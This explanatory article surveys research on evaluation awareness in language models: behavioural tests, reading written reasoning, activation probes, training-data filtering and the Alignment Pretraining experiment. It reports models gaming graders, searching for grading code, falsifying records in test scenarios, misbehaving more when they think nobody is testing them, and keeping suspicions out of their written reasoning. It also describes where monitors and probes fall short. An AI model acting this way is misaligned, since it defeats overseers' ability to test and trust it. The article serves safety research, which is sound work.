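In 2015 Cannell gave the example of a program that learns to play a game but never learns that it is in one, because nothing it sees on the screen contains that information. A language model, by contrast, learns from text that includes encyclopedia articles on language models, research papers on how to test them, and news reports about models that cheated. Its developers then train it to answer as a named assistant from a particular company.

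Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of what and where it is, and its ability to act on that knowledge. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, he describes about 12,000 questions that his team gave to 19 models. One task gives people and AI systems different instructions, such as answering in English or in German, so a model has to recognize that it is an AI to follow the right one. Many models found this surprisingly difficult. But when the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to write at length about its situation, it correctly guessed that it might be in a study of self-awareness in language models, though nobody had told it so.

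Evans reports that models generally do much better on these questions after the training that turns them into assistants. He thinks companies are implicitly trying to make their models aware of their situation. Companies have a good commercial reason to do this, since an assistant that believed it was a person might promise to phone a customer back.

Safety testers care most about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. They measure it by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, and examining its internal activity.

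### Asking the model

Needham and co-authors (2025) showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best model scored 0.83, while people scored up to about 0.92, according to Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026). On transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the best model scored 0.95.

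*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 new transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored their company's older ones. The two studies used different transcripts, so 0.89 doesn't show that models have nearly caught up with people.

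Whether a model calls a conversation a test depends heavily on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge transcripts from two tests based on realistic professional work. It almost never called them tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but it called at least 89 per cent of them tests when asked where the conversation came from. Both answers are reasonable, because the tasks resemble real work and the conversations did come from tests. The style of the transcript also matters, as all the judges found conversations written by Claude models more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

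Asking a model about tests may also make it suspect one. The AUROC depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, so it stays the same if the question raises every rating equally, but it would change if the question made the model more suspicious of some conversations than others. A model could also lie about what it had recognised, and Li and colleagues know of no study that has ruled this out. They treat the score as an upper limit on how well the model recognises tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own.

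Even a model that usually recognises tests would have trouble behaving well only in tests. If it recognised each one with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that it recognised all of 50 tests would be

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

A model's uncertainty about whether it is being tested gives testers some protection. This protection is weaker if the tests all share the same telltale features, or if the model misbehaves only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

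### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers have another language model search this text for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Unlike asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested, this method leaves the original test unchanged, but it finds only suspicions that the model writes down.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models show that a model's reasoning can be a misleading guide to whether it knows it is being tested. When the institute asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of the tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5, so somebody who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. *A Model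 Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from the system card for Opus 4.6, the report that Anthropic published about the model.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported the best-known increase in how often a model remarks that it might be in a test. It occurred in an experimental training run during the development of OpenAI's o3 model, at a stage that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. In tests of the model's conduct, the share of runs in which it remarked that its conduct might be being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. According to OpenAI's post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), the model had not trained on tests of that kind. The rate stayed at zero in tests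 of ability, so the model was not simply calling everything a test of its conduct.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asks how far the other 80 per cent of runs can be trusted. The model may have suspected a test in those runs without writing it down. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), he adds that the late version of the model regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents in one test seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how the test scored them.

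OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the story of the task. Its researchers found that the model sometimes called its overseers "watchers" or a "scoreboard", words they noticed only after reading many transcripts. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of runs in the late experimental version to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The released model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to keep its thoughts about grading out of its written reasoning. OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell which.

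The same uncertainty affects the system cards of 2026. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voicing awareness of conduct tests in 16 per cent of samples, against 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model recognises tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often. Anthropic says that its Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. Its card for Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

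### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a network's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes a text. The usual tool is a linear probe. Its designers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model is talking to a real user or to an evaluator. If aᵢ(real) and aᵢ(test) are the activations that the two prompts in pair i produce in one layer, the average difference over n pairs is

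v = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ(real) − aᵢ(test)).

The probe scores any new text by how far the activations it produces in the network point in the direction of v. A low score suggests that the network is processing the text as a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe trained on even simple data works on other texts, and that models may easily recognise current tests for deception. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same approach to models of many sizes. Devbunova describes its result as a regular increase in the signal as models grow from 270 million weights to 70 billion.

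In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for six models with 7 to 49 billion weights. In each model's best layer, the probe separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness. The models were also hardly more likely to mention a test when responding to the prompts that the probe rated as most test-like.

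The gap between probe and output could mean that models recognise tests without reporting it, or that the probe is detecting something else. Tests tend to look like exams and real requests like chat, so a probe might respond only to the layout. Devbunova checked this in a model with 8 billion weights by rewriting ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions and similar exercises. A standard probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. A probe trained on tests and ordinary requests in both layouts misclassified only 7.2 per cent. However, that probe was trained on other examples from the same four collections, so it may have learned to recognise the collections.

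Anthropic used activations as well as output to assess Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the internal analysis suggested in about 29 per cent of transcripts that the model was considering whether it was in a test. The notes also break the results down by single turns of conversation:

| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
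|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8 per cent of turns, and reading the output would have missed about 96 per cent of those (6.5 of the 6.8). But the model mentioned a test in 1.1 per cent of turns, and the internal analysis found no clear sign in about 73 per cent of those (0.8 of the 1.1).

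Probes are hard to check because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get round this by training a model with 27 billion weights to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave all mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried ten linear probes and two newer kinds of tool on the model's activations, but none could reliably predict the symbol.

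The symbol is an imperfect label, however. When a prompt reminded the model of its habit, the symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to a general-knowledge exam but only 5 per cent of answers to a well-known set of harmful requests. It also appeared in 14.8 per cent of answers to real users. The model seems to have learned mainly to mark questions that look like an exam. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case, so the tools' failure still suggests that subtler awareness may be hard to detect.

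### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Awareness of being tested matters only if models act on it. To find out whether they do, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning in their tests. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test, and less common when they inserted such remarks. The effect was clear but incomplete, perhaps because deleting the remarks does not remove everything that led the model to write them.

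Anthropic instead weakened the internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested. In the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some misconduct, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and little effect elsewhere. The model may therefore help with misuse somewhat more readily in real life than in tests. Anthropic also suggests another explanation, that the model recognises people with bad intentions partly by wondering whether it is being tested, which it would also do with real users.

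Results for smaller models vary. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 35 models with public weights and found the strongest signal of test awareness about halfway through the network. Adding that signal to a single layer hardly changed behaviour in the three models where its researchers tried it. Heidari and colleagues, however, made models talk about tests more often by adding their own signal. Overall, the evidence shows that some leading models behave somewhat better when they suspect a test, but nobody yet knows how much this inflates a given test result.

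### Removing texts about AI from the training data

Some researchers propose filtering training data to remove texts about the risks of AI, tests of AI systems, and AI systems that misbehave. The method would be the same as for biological weapons, but it would remove information about how people test the model and leave the model fewer examples of bad conduct to imitate. A language model learns to continue text, so if most of the AI systems described in its training data lie and seize power, it may predict that an AI assistant will do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

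There is some evidence that models learn about testers from the text they are trained on. OpenAI reports that the experimental model often used the word "Redwood" for anything to do with AI safety or testing. Redwood Research is an organisation that studies AI safety, and the model named it more often than it named OpenAI in the five scenarios the researchers examined.

But a model can also learn about tests from being rewarded in training. The rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent happened during reinforcement learning, long after the model had been trained on internet text. In related safety training, Apollo and OpenAI discarded every example in which the model had mentioned a test. Hobbhahn says that awareness still increased during a very short training run.

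### The "Alignment Pretraining" experiment

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled study of whether texts about AI make a model behave worse. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings, such as the computer HAL 9000, as evil. Their blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents.

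The other two models received the ordinary text plus artificial documents that made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that made bad choices in high-stakes situations, and the other's described systems that considered the bad choice and rejected it. The documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbooks and science fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether the effects would carry over. The table gives the share of bad choices before any training as an assistant.

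| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing texts about AI helped, and it lowered average ability by only about one percentage point after further training. Adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. All the models then received the same training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the examples only in the last 1 per cent of training before the assistant stage achieved most of the benefit.

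Random guessing would produce 50 per cent bad choices, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent may partly reflect a small model guessing at what an AI assistant would do. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. After both models were trained as assistants, the one first trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain as simple imitation. Tice and colleagues point out that their models are too small for realistic tests of deception.

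The experiment also did not measure whether the filtered model was worse at recognising tests. Its results are evidence against filtering as the best way to improve a model's character, but they do not show whether filtering could make tests more reliable. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might still remove detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help the model work out when it is being monitored.

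### What safety researchers would lose

The main argument against removing these texts is that developers want AI systems to help with safety research, and a model that has never read about deception or testing would be poor at it. Researchers already depend on such help. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write their scenarios from books, blog posts and interviews about AI safety. Heidari and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether other models had noticed a test.

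A developer could give a filtered model the missing texts in its prompt, or train one version for the public and another for research. Either solution would protect tests of the public version. But the research version would have information about how the tests worked, so its own test results would be the least reliable. Developers would also most need to trust this version, because it might be used to help design safeguards for later systems.

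They would also need to be selective. Knowing that AI exists and that companies test it does little to help a model recognise a particular test, and the model could probably infer both facts anyway. The names of test scenarios, their usual plots and how graders score them are contingent facts in Drexler's sense. The public would lose little if those were removed, though a model could still find them through a web search.

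### Making tests look like real use

Testers can instead leave a model's knowledge unchanged and give it fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI researchers have proposed starting from a real conversation, deleting the assistant's last reply and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original assistant remain. Even when they replaced the last nine messages, judges' ratings depended on which company's model had taken part in the original conversation.

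Hobbhahn says that building a good test now includes a stage for convincing the model that it is not being tested. Gaps in the model's knowledge make this harder, because a realistic detail can look like a mistake. For example, models are often wrong about the current date, so the true date may make them suspicious. Apollo once built a scenario about the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, but the model would not believe in an o4 or an o5 and insisted that the next model must be GPT-5. The testers had to rewrite the scenario to match its beliefs.
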